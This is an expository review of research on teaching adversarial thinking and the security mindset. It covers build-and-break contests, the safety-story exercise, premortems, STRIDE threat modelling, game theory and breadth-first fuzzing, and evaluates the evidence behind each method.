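For *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months examining 94 programs from four of these contests. They found 182 distinct vulnerabilities and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The team left out a protection | 50% | It encrypted the log but added nothing to detect changes |
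| The team misunderstood a protection | 56% | It made each log entry tamper-proof separately, so an attacker could still delete, copy or reorder entries |
| The team made a slip in a sound design | 21% | It checked whether a message had arrived before, but forgot to record each message for later checks |

78 per cent of the programs had a vulnerability from one of the first two causes. The team that protected each log entry separately had evidently thought about tampering, but it assumed that a log is safe if every line in it is genuine. A burglar who works at the gallery could still remove the line that records his arrival.

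About three quarters of the teams entered the contest as the last part of a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography, and participants averaged nearly nine years of software development experience. They also knew that other teams would attack their programs. Even so, in 45 per cent of programs the team made no attempt at some protection that was not obvious and that the specification left unstated. One team scrambled its log by XORing it with a repeated key, the method Yudkowsky attributes to the inventor of Fast XOR.

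Knowing that an attack was coming was therefore not enough to make people find the gaps in their own designs. The data do not show why, and each possible explanation calls for different training. Some teams may have forgotten what they had learned, some may have run out of time after working on features that earned points, and some may never have asked what encryption left unprotected.

The contest was also much better at revealing slips than errors of understanding. Other teams exploited all but one of the slips, or 97 per cent, but only 71 per cent of the vulnerabilities from the other two causes. The researchers had to read the code to find 42 of the 182 vulnerabilities, although an average of 27 teams had examined each program. The builders did not hear about these 42 flaws, though other teams may have noticed some of them and lacked the time to produce the working attack that the contest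 required.

A builder whose program survives such a contest can be fairly confident that she has made no careless mistakes, but less confident that her design is right. A teacher could test the designs more thoroughly by having an expert review the ones that survive, or by accepting a written argument that an attack is possible when the attack would take too long to run. An expert would then have to judge each argument, which the automatic scoring was meant to avoid.

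Teams that kept security-critical code in one place, instead of repeating it throughout the program, had less to get right and made significantly fewer slips. The choice of language also mattered. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, a later analysis of the contests, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2020) found that programs in languages that automatically prevent certain errors with data and memory were 11 times less likely to have a security flaw than programs in C or C++, though the C and C++ programs were the fastest. The language itself is a likely cause of the difference, because Ruef and colleagues found that mistakes with memory accounted for almost all of the extra insecurity, although more careful teams may also have preferred the safer languages. A contest that rewards both speed and security gives students a reason to weigh one against the other when they choose a language.

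The contest gives students little repeated practice. A team works on one program for two weeks, learns how others broke it, repairs it and then stops. Teams with no chance of a prize sometimes skip the repairs. Fulton, Votipka and colleagues studied 14 teams in a three-week undergraduate course organised around a secure-coding competition (*Understanding the How and the Why*), so the format can fit into a short course. In a longer course, students could build a second, different system, and the instructor could check whether those who forgot to detect tampering in the first remembered to do so in the second.

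### Students as game designers

Undergraduates at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic design capture-the-flag games for other people to play. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes the 12-week course, which takes up to 18 students. The students play a sample game, learn some common attacks, and then work in pairs to choose a vulnerability, write a story around it and divide the attack into levels. The game runs on a *cyber range*, a set of simulated computers that players can attack without doing harm. Members of the university's security team try each game a week before an open day, when anyone in the faculty can come and play.

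Unlike solvers, the designers of a game have to understand the flaw well enough to leave it open while closing every other route to the flag, so they need to defend the system as well as plan an attack on it. They also have to foresee what someone who doesn't know the answer will try. The test run suggests that this is difficult, since designers who know the solution easily forget how the problem looks without it. Students estimated that their games would take 30 minutes on average, but six of the ten expert testers needed longer, by an average of 20 minutes.

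Students who finish this course can take another, in which each writes a tutorial on securing a particular service. The cyber range can then attack the service automatically, so a learner sees at once whether her defences work, without needing a class of opponents. However, this tests her defences only against attacks that the tutorial's author has thought of.

The evidence for these courses is mostly opinions about the games. At the open day in December 2017, visitors rated the educational value as high or huge after 32 of 41 plays. Nine of the ten experts also rated it high. Neither group judged how much the designers had learned, and the researchers did not test the designers' ability to find flaws before or after the course.

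### Whether to teach attack first

Kranch, who taught at the US Military Academy, argues that every security course should start with attack, even one that trains defenders. He reviewed 135 concepts from three lists of what security students should know and set aside 19, such as law and communication, that a teacher could add to any course. Of the remaining 116, he judged that teaching through attack covers 103 and teaching through defence covers 110, with 97 covered by both. He concluded that the two approaches teach much the same material, so the choice between them should depend on how they affect students' motivation.

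He thinks attacking motivates students better than defending because attackers expect to fail repeatedly and then enjoy succeeding. When his undergraduates entered an attack-defence contest in 2017, they found flaws in two services. The leading teams had already patched both, but the students could still take flags from weaker teams and regarded that as a victory. A defender's best result is that nothing happens, and in large defence exercises, where students protect a network against professional attackers, the students usually lose. At a national college contest in 2017, at least two of every team's twelve services failed repeatedly, and one team had trouble with all twelve.

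The argument fits the prediction from research on expertise that attackers get better feedback than defenders. But much of Kranch's case against defence is about beginners facing professionals, and a teacher can avoid that mismatch by having students defend against classmates, as Cappos and Weiss's students did with their monitors. Those students said that attacking and learning from one another's code was more rewarding than handing in work for a teacher to mark.

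Kranch's count also weights every concept equally. Those he considers teachable only through defence include identifying security goals, devising a defence and designing secure protocols. A student who lacks them could break many systems and still not know how to build a better one. Kranch also claims that only attack develops the security mindset, but this is close to true by definition, because he defines defensive teaching largely as learning principles and following checklists. He did not compare students taught in the two ways.

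Teaching attack first may still be sensible for beginners if defence follows, but often it does not. Only five of the 31 exercises in *HackEd* asked students to write secure code. Eight organisers said it is hard to check whether a student has fixed a flaw, and seven preferred to concentrate on attack. Build-and-break assignments make checking easier by having other students do it.

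## Exercises for finding false assumptions in one's own design

In a build-and-break assignment, other students show a designer which of her assumptions were wrong. Most designers have no one trying to break their system, at least while it is still being designed and mistakes are easy to correct. Several exercises are meant to help designers find their mistakes at that stage, alone or with colleagues.

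### Writing out the safety story

Yudkowsky suggests an exercise near the end of *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He describes a system's security as resting on a story about why the system is safe. The exercise is to write that story down, check that it includes all the factual assumptions it needs, and ask about each one, "Do I actually believe this?"

Most of the difficulty is in the wording, because the story must not mention what the designer wants to happen. In the dialogue, a beginner starts with "The login system works to keep out attackers", which only restates the result she hopes for. The expert then considers "Nobody can guess the password", but this is a prediction that the attacker will fail, with no reason given. The beginner explains that the password is too hard to guess, but what counts as "too hard" depends on how much security the owner wants. Her next answer,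 that the password has high enough entropy that the attacker can't try enough guesses, has the same problem with the word "enough".

She gives up, and the expert supplies the two statements she was hoping for: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total. An attacker and a defender could agree on whether these statements are true, even though they want opposite things.

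A password chosen uniformly with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses. Four words drawn at random from a list of about 5,800 would be roughly as hard. The number of possible passwords is

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵,

so an attacker who makes a trillion different guesses at one password will find it with probability

10¹² ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.09 per cent,

or about 1 in 1,100. Whether that risk is acceptable is up to the owner, and is a separate question from whether the two statements are true.

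The word "can" in the second statement still needs explaining, so Yudkowsky breaks it into three further beliefs. The system rejects attempts less than one second apart, the attacker keeps trying for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. If each connection allows one guess a second for 30 days, he can make at most

30 × 86,400 × 300,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses,

which is within the trillion. This reading applies the one-second limit to each connection separately. If it applied to the whole account, extra connections would not help the attacker, and he would get only about 2.6 million guesses. But then anyone could keep the real owner out by guessing once a second. A programmer who had written only "the system limits guesses" might not notice that she had to choose.

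All three beliefs could be true and the attacker could still make far more than a trillion guesses. They concern guesses that he submits to the login page. If he has copied the file of password hashes, he can test guesses on his own computers, where the one-second limit doesn't apply. Suppose he can test 10 billion a second. He will reach a trillion in 100 seconds, and will have tried every possible password after

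1.1 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 110,000 seconds,

or about 31 hours. Yudkowsky had not forgotten that someone might steal the file, since he recommends preparing for it earlier in the dialogue. But the story now depends on an assumption that nobody has written down, which is that every guess goes through the login page.

A designer who notices this can guard the file more carefully or change the design so that the theft matters less. Six random words instead of four would give about 75 bits of entropy, and trying every combination at the same speed would take about 120,000 years. Users would have more to remember. This change is a small example of deep security, because the passwords would remain safe from guessing even if somebody copied the file.

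The statement about entropy may also be misleading. Suppose that one user in ten chooses "password" and the rest receive random passwords with 56 bits of entropy. The overall distribution of passwords has nearly 51 bits, yet an attacker who tries "password" first gets into a tenth of the accounts. The calculation above is safe only if a computer chooses all the passwords at random. A designer who lets users choose their own passwords has to find out how they choose them.

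Yudkowsky offers the exercise as a guess. The expert in his dialogue says she is "wildly guessing" that it might train a deep security mindset. He hopes it will help people who already have good ordinary paranoia and some innate talent. He also described it because he wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with more factual statements about how an AI system learns.

The rule against wishes at least gives beginners some feedback. A student can underline "secure", "properly" and "enough" in a classmate's story without being an expert. The underlines show the writer which sentences are unfinished, but not whether a finished sentence is true or whether another one is missing. In the art gallery contest, the team that protected each log entry separately could have written a story with no wishes and no false sentences, and still not noticed that a burglar could delete an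 entry. The team might have found the gap by asking how the log could fail even if every sentence in the story were true.

### Supposing that the plan has failed

A *premortem* asks much the same question about a project. It was devised by Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, explains that people in an ordinary critiquing session ask what might go wrong, whereas people in a premortem assume that the project has already failed and ask what did go wrong. The procedure is simple:

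1. Everyone learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, working alone.
4. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete.
5. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

The National Weather Service's handout *The Pre‐Mortem*, taken from an earlier book by Klein, allows about an hour for the exercise. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a disaster so embarrassing that the team members have stopped speaking to each other. The crystal ball does not show the cause.

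One possible benefit of a premortem is that people share what they already know, which is different from discovering an assumption that nobody had questioned. Klein describes a premortem in a military project to develop algorithms for people planning air campaigns. A team member who had been silent said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it until then.

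It might also help someone who works alone. The inventor of Fast XOR defends his cipher when someone asks what could go wrong. If he has to accept that somebody broke it last night, he has nothing left to defend, and he may start thinking about how they did it. That would get around what Yudkowsky calls the political off-switch. But if he truly cannot take an attacker's view, he will probably say that somebody sabotaged his code.

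Klein supports the method with an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He says they found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this overstates the result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons than those who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the extra ones could all be far-fetched.

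Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. They also regained the most confidence after proposing solutions.

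Losing confidence in a plan is useful only if people were overconfident in it, and a premortem could make them doubt a good plan too. The students' confidence may have recovered because they had fixed real problems, or just because they felt better after doing something about them. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have used some plans with known flaws and some without, and checked whether confidence ended up higher in the better ones.

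In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university that reported a potential security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. Students who did a premortem on this security plan lost more confidence in it than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, the researchers found no significant difference between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups. This is mildly encouraging for a designer without a team, although such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

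The plan would have made a good test of the security mindset. An email that reports a breach, sets a deadline and threatens to cut off access looks a lot like phishing, so a university that sends such emails teaches people to obey phishing emails. The researchers could have counted how many students in each group noticed this problem, but they reported only confidence in the plan and understanding of it.

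In a 2016 experiment that Collins also describes, Gallop and colleagues came closer to measuring whether a premortem finds real flaws. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to examine a plan to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse, so that it would detonate near its target instead of having to hit it. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used rated each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored highly on both. They were also better at identifying serious risks that people had missed in the historical case the scenario was based on.

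The historical comparison is valuable because the experts could check the teams' answers against real events. But everyone worked on the same scenario, and with four to six people per team, there can have been only about 17 to 25 teams. The teams were also examining somebody else's plan, so nobody had to admit their own mistake.

In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams examined the plans for their own year-long projects. On average, they thought of 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent or reduce failure. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, for example because they had too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams scaled them back. Finding a weakness in one's own design may be easier than giving up the feature that causes it. Simplifying a game would have been closer to deep security, since a removed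 level cannot have bugs or delay the project. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these problems the teams would have found without the premortem.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a version of the premortem called *Murphyjitsu*. The name combines Murphy's law with ju-jitsu. A person imagines that her plan has failed and notices how surprised she feels. If she isn't very surprised, she asks what most likely went wrong and changes the plan to prevent it. She repeats this until a failure would shock her.

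Suppose someone plans to go to the gym on Monday after work. She imagines that it is Monday night and she didn't go. This doesn't surprise her, because she probably left her shoes at home. She packs a bag now and repeats the exercise. This time she imagines a meeting running late, so she moves the visit to Tuesday morning.

Surprise is a reasonable guide for a planner who has seen many similar plans fail and knows the usual causes. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, it is a worse guide to the security of a system, because designers rarely get such feedback. A designer who has never thought about a stolen hash file would be shocked if an attacker guessed a password with 50 bits of entropy, so her false assumption would lead her to stop the premortem. Writing out the safety story makes her examine beliefs she feels sure of, which suggests doing it before the premortem.

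### Working from a list of threats

A designer may also miss a false assumption because she doesn't know what attackers do. STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft, gives her six categories of threat to consider and is named after their initials.

| Category | Meaning | Example for a website with passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | A fake login page collects passwords |
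| Tampering | Changing something without permission | An intruder replaces the administrator's password hash with his own |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A customer denies placing an order, and the site has no record |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | Someone copies the file of hashes |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | A flood of login attempts stops real users from getting in |
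| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An ordinary user gets an administrator's access |

The designer first draws a diagram of the system's users, programs and stored data, with arrows for the information that moves between them, and lists her security assumptions. Some categories of threat apply only to certain parts of the diagram. For example, somebody might impersonate a user, or a user might deny having done something, while stored data is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For each part of the diagram and each category that applies to it, the designer works through a branching checklist of specific threats, discards those that her assumptions rule out, and documents the rest.

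STRIDE would probably have exposed the hidden assumption in the password example. The file of hashes is stored data, so the designer has to consider information disclosure, including what happens if someone copies the file. The method also fits Shostack's advice to give engineers steps that start from their own designs.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, examined how well beginners use the technique. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to analyze a system for publishing newspapers online. They attended lectures on the technique and then had about ten days to finish the analysis. Security experts checked each threat the teams reported and counted the threats the teams had missed.

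| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |
| Correct threats found per hour, excluding time spent documenting them | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the third year, the teams added their own security controls to the system before analysing it, and their diagrams were more than three times as large. That may explain why they worked more slowly. With only four teams, the other differences between the years mean little.

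The teams overlooked about two thirds of the applicable threats on checklists they had been given. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. The experts accepted a threat as correct only if they could clearly relate it to an item on the checklists, so the study does not show whether STRIDE helps people think of attacks that the checklists don't cover.

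One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its work, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time did not tend to find more. The students generally thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty, and they did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that considered the main step harder tended to identify more threats, perhaps because they better understood how much there was to do. A student who feels she has completed the method may have less reason to keep looking than one who started with a blank page.

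The third-year teams also wrote security requirements for login and access control, both before and after using STRIDE. At first, all four assumed that the system had some way of checking who people were, although the researchers had explicitly asked them to deal with this. The beginner in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes much the same assumption, that the login system works. The teams also ignored the possibility that the access controls might fail.

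Afterwards the teams required passwords that were hard to guess, encrypted connections and login sessions that expired. They often considered how the website could prove its identity to customers, and they added further protections in case the access controls failed. By then each team had spent an average of 74 hours on the analysis, and some of the improvement may have come from knowing the system better or having a second attempt. The researchers describe these observations as preliminary and call for a controlled experiment.

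The *Security Cards*, from the University of Washington, are less prescriptive. They cover four subjects: the human impact of an attack and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, recommends that participants read at least one card on each subject, sort the cards within each subject by relevance and risk to the system, and discuss the order, without rejecting unlikely or illogical ideas yet. Starting with people may help a group think of dangers that STRIDE's definitions make easy to overlook, such as an abusive parent reading a child's glucose levels, which the system isn't supposed to hide from him.

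Mead, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compared the cards with STRIDE and a third method called *Persona non Grata*, in which people describe a particular attacker's motives, goals and skills, then work out what he would do. Her example, based on a real case in Queensland in 2000, is a man who was turned down for a job and takes revenge by making pumping stations release raw sewage.

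More than 250 people, from novices to professionals, took part in the comparison. They worked in teams on two systems, an aircraft maintenance app and a drone, and learned a different method for each.

| Method | Teams | What Mead found |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Great differences between teams |
| Security Cards | 23 | The most types of threat, but also substantial differences between teams |
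| Persona non Grata | 17 | A narrower range of threats, but the most consistent results |

No method led teams to report more than half of the valid threats. The rate of false threats is less clear, because some teams reported types of threat that were not on a list made by professionals. Mead notes that these may have been mistakes or merely unusual. This problem would affect any test that compares people's ideas with an expert's list, because an original attack will look like an error unless a marker examines it separately.

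Because teams' results differ, combining them could reveal more threats. If three teams each found 40 per cent of the threats independently, they would together find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. Teams with the same training would find more of the same threats, so the gain would be smaller. Mead also proposed combining the methods, using the Security Cards to produce ideas and then discarding attackers who had no realistic means of attack. The Software Engineering Institute has since summarised twelve methods without recommending any one over the others.

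### Whether prompts build a habit or replace one

A designer who uses STRIDE has to ask about information disclosure every time she draws a data store. After 20 designs, she might start asking the question by herself, or she might never learn to because the method always prompts her. These studies cannot show which happens, since the researchers measured what people did while using a method or immediately afterwards.

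Klein believes that a premortem also makes a team more sensitive to early signs of trouble once the project begins. If he is right, it improves what Schoenmakers and colleagues call monitoring. But according to Collins, the only research Klein cites is the 1989 experiment, which counted the reasons people gave and did not track what they noticed during a project.

Research on transfer gives some reason for optimism. Gick and Holyoak's subjects did much better with a hint, and each of STRIDE's six categories can serve as a hint to a designer who remembers them. "Spoofing" applies just as well to a person who collects somebody else's prescription as to a fake login page. The question from the safety-story exercise, "Why do I believe that?", is even more general. But the designer still has to remember to use these hints at the pharmacy, where no exercise prompts her to.

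An employer may not care whether the prompts build a habit. If a card leads someone to ask about the stolen hash file, the company can fix the problem just as well as if she had thought of it herself. The company can also require a premortem or a STRIDE analysis for every new product, so nobody has to remember to suggest one. This would partly address Kohno and Johnson's concern that threat modelling helps only if people know to apply it, but it would not help with the many arrangements that nobody thinks of as products, such as how a receptionist decides whom to let in.

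Instructors could test whether students still need the prompts by gradually removing them. Students might use the full checklists on their first design, only the names of the six categories on their second, and nothing on their third. A comparison group would use the full checklists on the first two designs and nothing on the third. If both groups did badly on the third, students had mostly been relying on the prompts. If only the comparison group did badly, that would suggest that prompts can build the habit, but only if students also practise without them before the course ends.

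## Controlled trials and tests of adversarial thinking

To compare trained people with untrained ones, a researcher needs a task she can score, and therefore a definition of adversarial thinking. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) complained that teachers usually define it as the ability to think like a hacker, which doesn't tell anyone what to teach or how to mark it. They divided it into a hacker's technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning, based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts.

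They illustrate all three with an intruder whom Clifford Stoll described in 1988. The intruder knew the Unix operating system as well as a professional administrator did. One text editor had a mail feature that moved files into other users' directories. He saw that it could also move a file into the system's own directory, and he used this to take full control of the computer. The editor's developers had probably never considered that possibility, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send mail to the system. He then altered the logs to hide his visits and left himself ways back in.

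The trick with the mail feature is closest to what Schneier noticed about the ant farm. Someone could be very good at covering their tracks and still miss the trick, because a person strong in one of Sternberg's three kinds of intelligence need not be strong in the others. A test of one ability may therefore be a poor measure of the others.

### Two hours of game theory

For *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (2017), Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues taught cybersecurity students basic game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and tested their strategic reasoning before and after. They report that two hours of teaching significantly improved the students' ability to anticipate what others would do.

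*Invitation to Cybersecurity*, Hamman's later textbook, teaches an idea from this field called *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player makes the obvious choice. A level-1 player expects opponents to do that and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In one example, a person hides something in one of a row of boxes and another guesses which. One box has a different label, which makes it the obvious choice. People also tend to avoid the ends of a row, so the third box attracts anyone who wants a slightly less obvious choice.

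According to *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, 45 per cent of hiders and 54 per cent of seekers choose the third box, while only 11 per cent of seekers choose the rightmost box. A hider who thought a step further and used the rightmost box instead of the third would therefore lose to 11 per cent of these seekers rather than 54 per cent.

A student who has just learned to count levels would have an advantage in any test using games like this, because she has been taught what to ask. Some of the students' comments in Hamman and Hopkinson (2017, *Cybersecurity Curriculum Development Initiatives*) repeat terms they had been taught. One student said they naturally went to level 1 but now thought there might be "a 2nd or 3rd level". Another said that game theory helps because you no longer assume your opponent will be "a complete idiot". The second student's change of attitude would be useful against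 a real intruder.

A teacher could test whether students had learned the skill or only the vocabulary by setting a problem that isn't a game. She might tell them that an intruder knows which log the administrators read each morning, and ask where else to look for him. If trained students gave better answers than untrained ones, and the marker did not know who had been trained, the lesson would have taught more than vocabulary.

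The abstract of the 2017 paper gives no effect size and mentions no comparison group, without which nobody can tell how much of the students' improvement came from having seen that kind of question before. The textbook nevertheless calls game theory a proven way to improve strategic reasoning and says people can learn strategic thinking relatively easily. Even if that is right, it doesn't contradict Schneier's doubt that teachers could easily instil the habit of noticing flaws.

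More game theory also would not close the gap between the two abilities. Hamman and Hopkinson quote the computer scientist Fred Schneider's observation that game theory completely specifies what each player can do, whereas in security, working out the possible actions is a central part of the problem. The hider and seeker, for example, can both see all the boxes. In *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory* (Hamman, 2016), level-k reasoning helps a defender divide scarce protection among the parts of a system by predicting where attackers will concentrate. But a defender who had never thought of sending mail to the system directory would not have put that directory on the list of things to protect.

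### A rule for when to give up

Capture-the-flag players get little practice in deciding when to abandon a program. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020), Nosco, Marrero and colleagues tested a procedure that largely determines this for beginners.

The procedure relies on *fuzzing*, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records those that crash it. Somebody first has to write a *harness*, code that delivers these inputs to the right part of the program. Writing one can be easy for a program that reads a file and much harder for one that exchanges a series of messages over a network.

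Nosco and colleagues thought that hackers tend to choose a piece of software and spend a long time on it before they see any sign of bugs. They called this a *depth-first* search and proposed a *breadth-first* one instead, in which the team collects a long list of programs and beginners attempt only what they can do with tools they already know. A beginner who gets stuck writes down what she has learned, passes the program to a more experienced colleague and starts on another. Once fuzzing starts on a program, everyone leaves it alone until the results arrive.

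Twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command took part, in two teams of six balanced by experience. Eight of the 15 original applicants had been hacking for less than a year. After a day of training and tests, each team spent four working days using either a depth-first or a breadth-first strategy, then four using the other. They searched an old version of OpenWrt, software that runs on internet routers. Teams examined two programs when working depth-first and could choose from about 1,000 others when working breadth-first. The researchers then ran every fuzzing harness for 24 hours, three times, because fuzzing involves chance.

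| Team and strategy | Harnesses written | Distinct bugs found in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first, first week | 8 | 3, 2 and 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first, second week | 42 | 31, 23 and 40 |
| Team B, breadth-first, first week | 61 | 42, 49 and 40 |
| Team B, depth-first, second week | 12 | 4, 4 and 4 |

Each team found more than ten times as many bugs with the breadth-first strategy. Because the teams swapped strategies, neither a difference in skill between them nor practice in the first week can explain the result. Only the breadth-first searches found flaws that let an attacker write outside the memory a program had set aside, which are often serious.

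The result is less certain than the reported probability of 0.002 implies, because the calculation counts the three runs as separate observations even though they used the same harnesses, written by the same two teams. The runs rule out chance variation in fuzzing as the cause of the difference, but they don't measure how much the result would vary with other people. The two team leaders were also investigators who favoured the breadth-first strategy, though they tried not to let this affect how they led.

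The breadth-first teams also had far more bugs to find and easier programs to search. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it is why the strategy works. Their argument holds for someone who wants as many bugs as possible, such as a bounty hunter, but it doesn't help someone who has to find out whether one particular program is safe. Google researchers who concentrated on the Safari browser found 26 bugs in a year.

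### Productive without being more skilled

The experiment also shows what beginners gain when somebody writes down part of an expert's method. Votipka's interviews had already yielded a list of the steps that hackers follow, and Nosco and colleagues added an initial step for choosing a target. They suggested estimating the profit from examining a program as

*P* = (*L* × *V*) − (*T* × *S*),

where *L* is the likelihood of success, *V* its value, *T* the time required and *S* the skill required. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, so the formula is mainly a reminder of four things to consider. A beginner is especially bad at estimating *L* and *T*. The instruction to choose programs she could finish in about two hours, and to give up when progress stops, spares her most of the estimating.

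The volunteers all thought the breadth-first strategy was easier to start with and easier for novices to contribute to. They also felt less frustrated using it, which could matter a good deal to the many beginners who abandon security exercises. Jared Ziegler, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that newcomers often have little to do except practice problems, such as capture the flag, until they have learned a wide range of skills. Under the new procedure, they could do useful work in their first week.

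It is less clear whether they became better at finding flaws. The volunteers took a one-hour test after their initial training, another at the halfway point and a third at the end. Each test contained five programs they had not seen in the earlier tests, and they scored one point for each working harness, bug found and bug reproduced. The scores did not differ significantly between the three tests, but the p-value of 0.02024 was only just above the threshold of 0.020 that the researchers had set. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. All 12 said they had learned something, and they felt better prepared than before, so a survey alone would have suggested that the fortnight was a clear success.

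A beginner can follow the rule about giving up without knowing why it works, just as a designer can follow STRIDE without learning to ask its questions unprompted. The researchers could have tested whether the volunteers had learned an expert's judgement by giving them 20 unfamiliar programs, asking which were worth an afternoon's search for bugs, and comparing their answers with the bugs found in a long search of each program.

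### What students can do at the start

Adversarial thinking is less rare than some practitioners suppose if people can do it before being taught. In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) looked for this ability among students in an introductory programming course at Brown University in autumn 2020. Two thirds of the students were in their first year, and most had little or no education in security. Alongside their programming homework, they read an article or watched a video about computing and society, then answered a question in up to three paragraphs.

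The researchers marked a sample of answers to seven of these questions. They gave an answer credit if it considered other people's aims or experiences, hidden assumptions, or uses of a system that its designers had not intended. They gave separate credit to students who experimented with a system and reflected on what happened.

| Task | Answers that considered other people, assumptions or unintended uses | Answers that experimented and reflected |
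|---|---|---|
| Trick a plagiarism detector without changing a text's meaning | 5 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Explain how combining many people's opinions can give bad results | 22 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Examine how four websites handle names | 15 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Find similar YouTube searches with very different results | 19 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Explain how a popular system forces users to live with its designers' choices | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
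| Find ways to abuse the class's discussion forum | 23 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Name human qualities that user profiles might mishandle | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The discussion forum task comes closest to a test of ordinary paranoia, and nearly everyone managed it. One student noticed that the forum put a yellow star beside the names of teaching staff, and that anyone could add a star emoji to the end of a surname. SmartWater has the same kind of flaw, because people treat a mark as proof of something even though anyone can put it there. Another student pointed out that the forum's designers seemed to assume that only students would abuse it.

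To trick the plagiarism detector, students replaced letters with symbols that look the same to a person but that a computer treats as different characters, changed the spacing, and used rules of logic to rewrite sentences. Young and Krishnamurthi note that criminals use similar tricks, such as sending email from "paypa1", with the digit 1 in place of the final letter. The students could do this without knowing how to build a plagiarism detector, a search engine or a forum. The result supports Schneier's view that beginners can ask useful questions about a system before they know much about its technology.

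The study is weaker evidence about people with no preparation. Before looking for abuses of the forum, the students had watched a talk about designing for safety that was full of examples from real systems. They had discussed the dangers of computing once in class, and markers typically wrote about 50 words of feedback on each answer. Brown is highly selective, and the students had passed a month-long programming course to get into the class. Many were taking only one course instead of the usual four because of the pandemic, so they may have had more time than usual to think.

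The course's professor and a teaching assistant marked the answers. They agreed on 97 per cent of their final codings, which shows that they applied the same standard, but both could still have been too generous to students they had taught. The standard was also low, since one plausible misuse earned the same credit as five ingenious ones.

All these results are consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because the students were criticising software that somebody else had designed, whereas the inventor of Fast XOR could not see the flaws in his own cipher. But the study counts against the broader claim that few people can imagine how a system might be abused. Although there were only 24 answers, 23 were successful, which would be very unlikely if fewer than three quarters of such students could do it.

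The column on experiments gives some idea of how much depended on the instructions. Young and Krishnamurthi thought the question about designers' choices was well suited to creating an account under another identity and exploring a website as that person. The instructions did not mention this, and none of the 20 sampled groups did it in a way that earned credit. When the instructions told students to try things, about half the answers also reflected on what the students had tried. The students may have done only what the homework required.

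### Measuring what students understand

Researchers who invent their own tasks cannot easily compare their students with anyone else's. Alan Sherman of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and colleagues developed the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory to provide a common test. A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers reflect mistakes students actually make, so students who have misunderstood the subject will find one of them tempting. Physicists had used such tests for decades to compare ways of teaching mechanics.

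Sherman's group first used the *Delphi method* to choose what to test. In this method, experts rate topics separately, see a summary of one another's ratings and reasons, and then rate the topics again. The chosen topics centred on adversarial thinking, such as identifying vulnerabilities and likely attackers, and devising a defence. The researchers then interviewed students about short scenarios to find out what mistakes they made.

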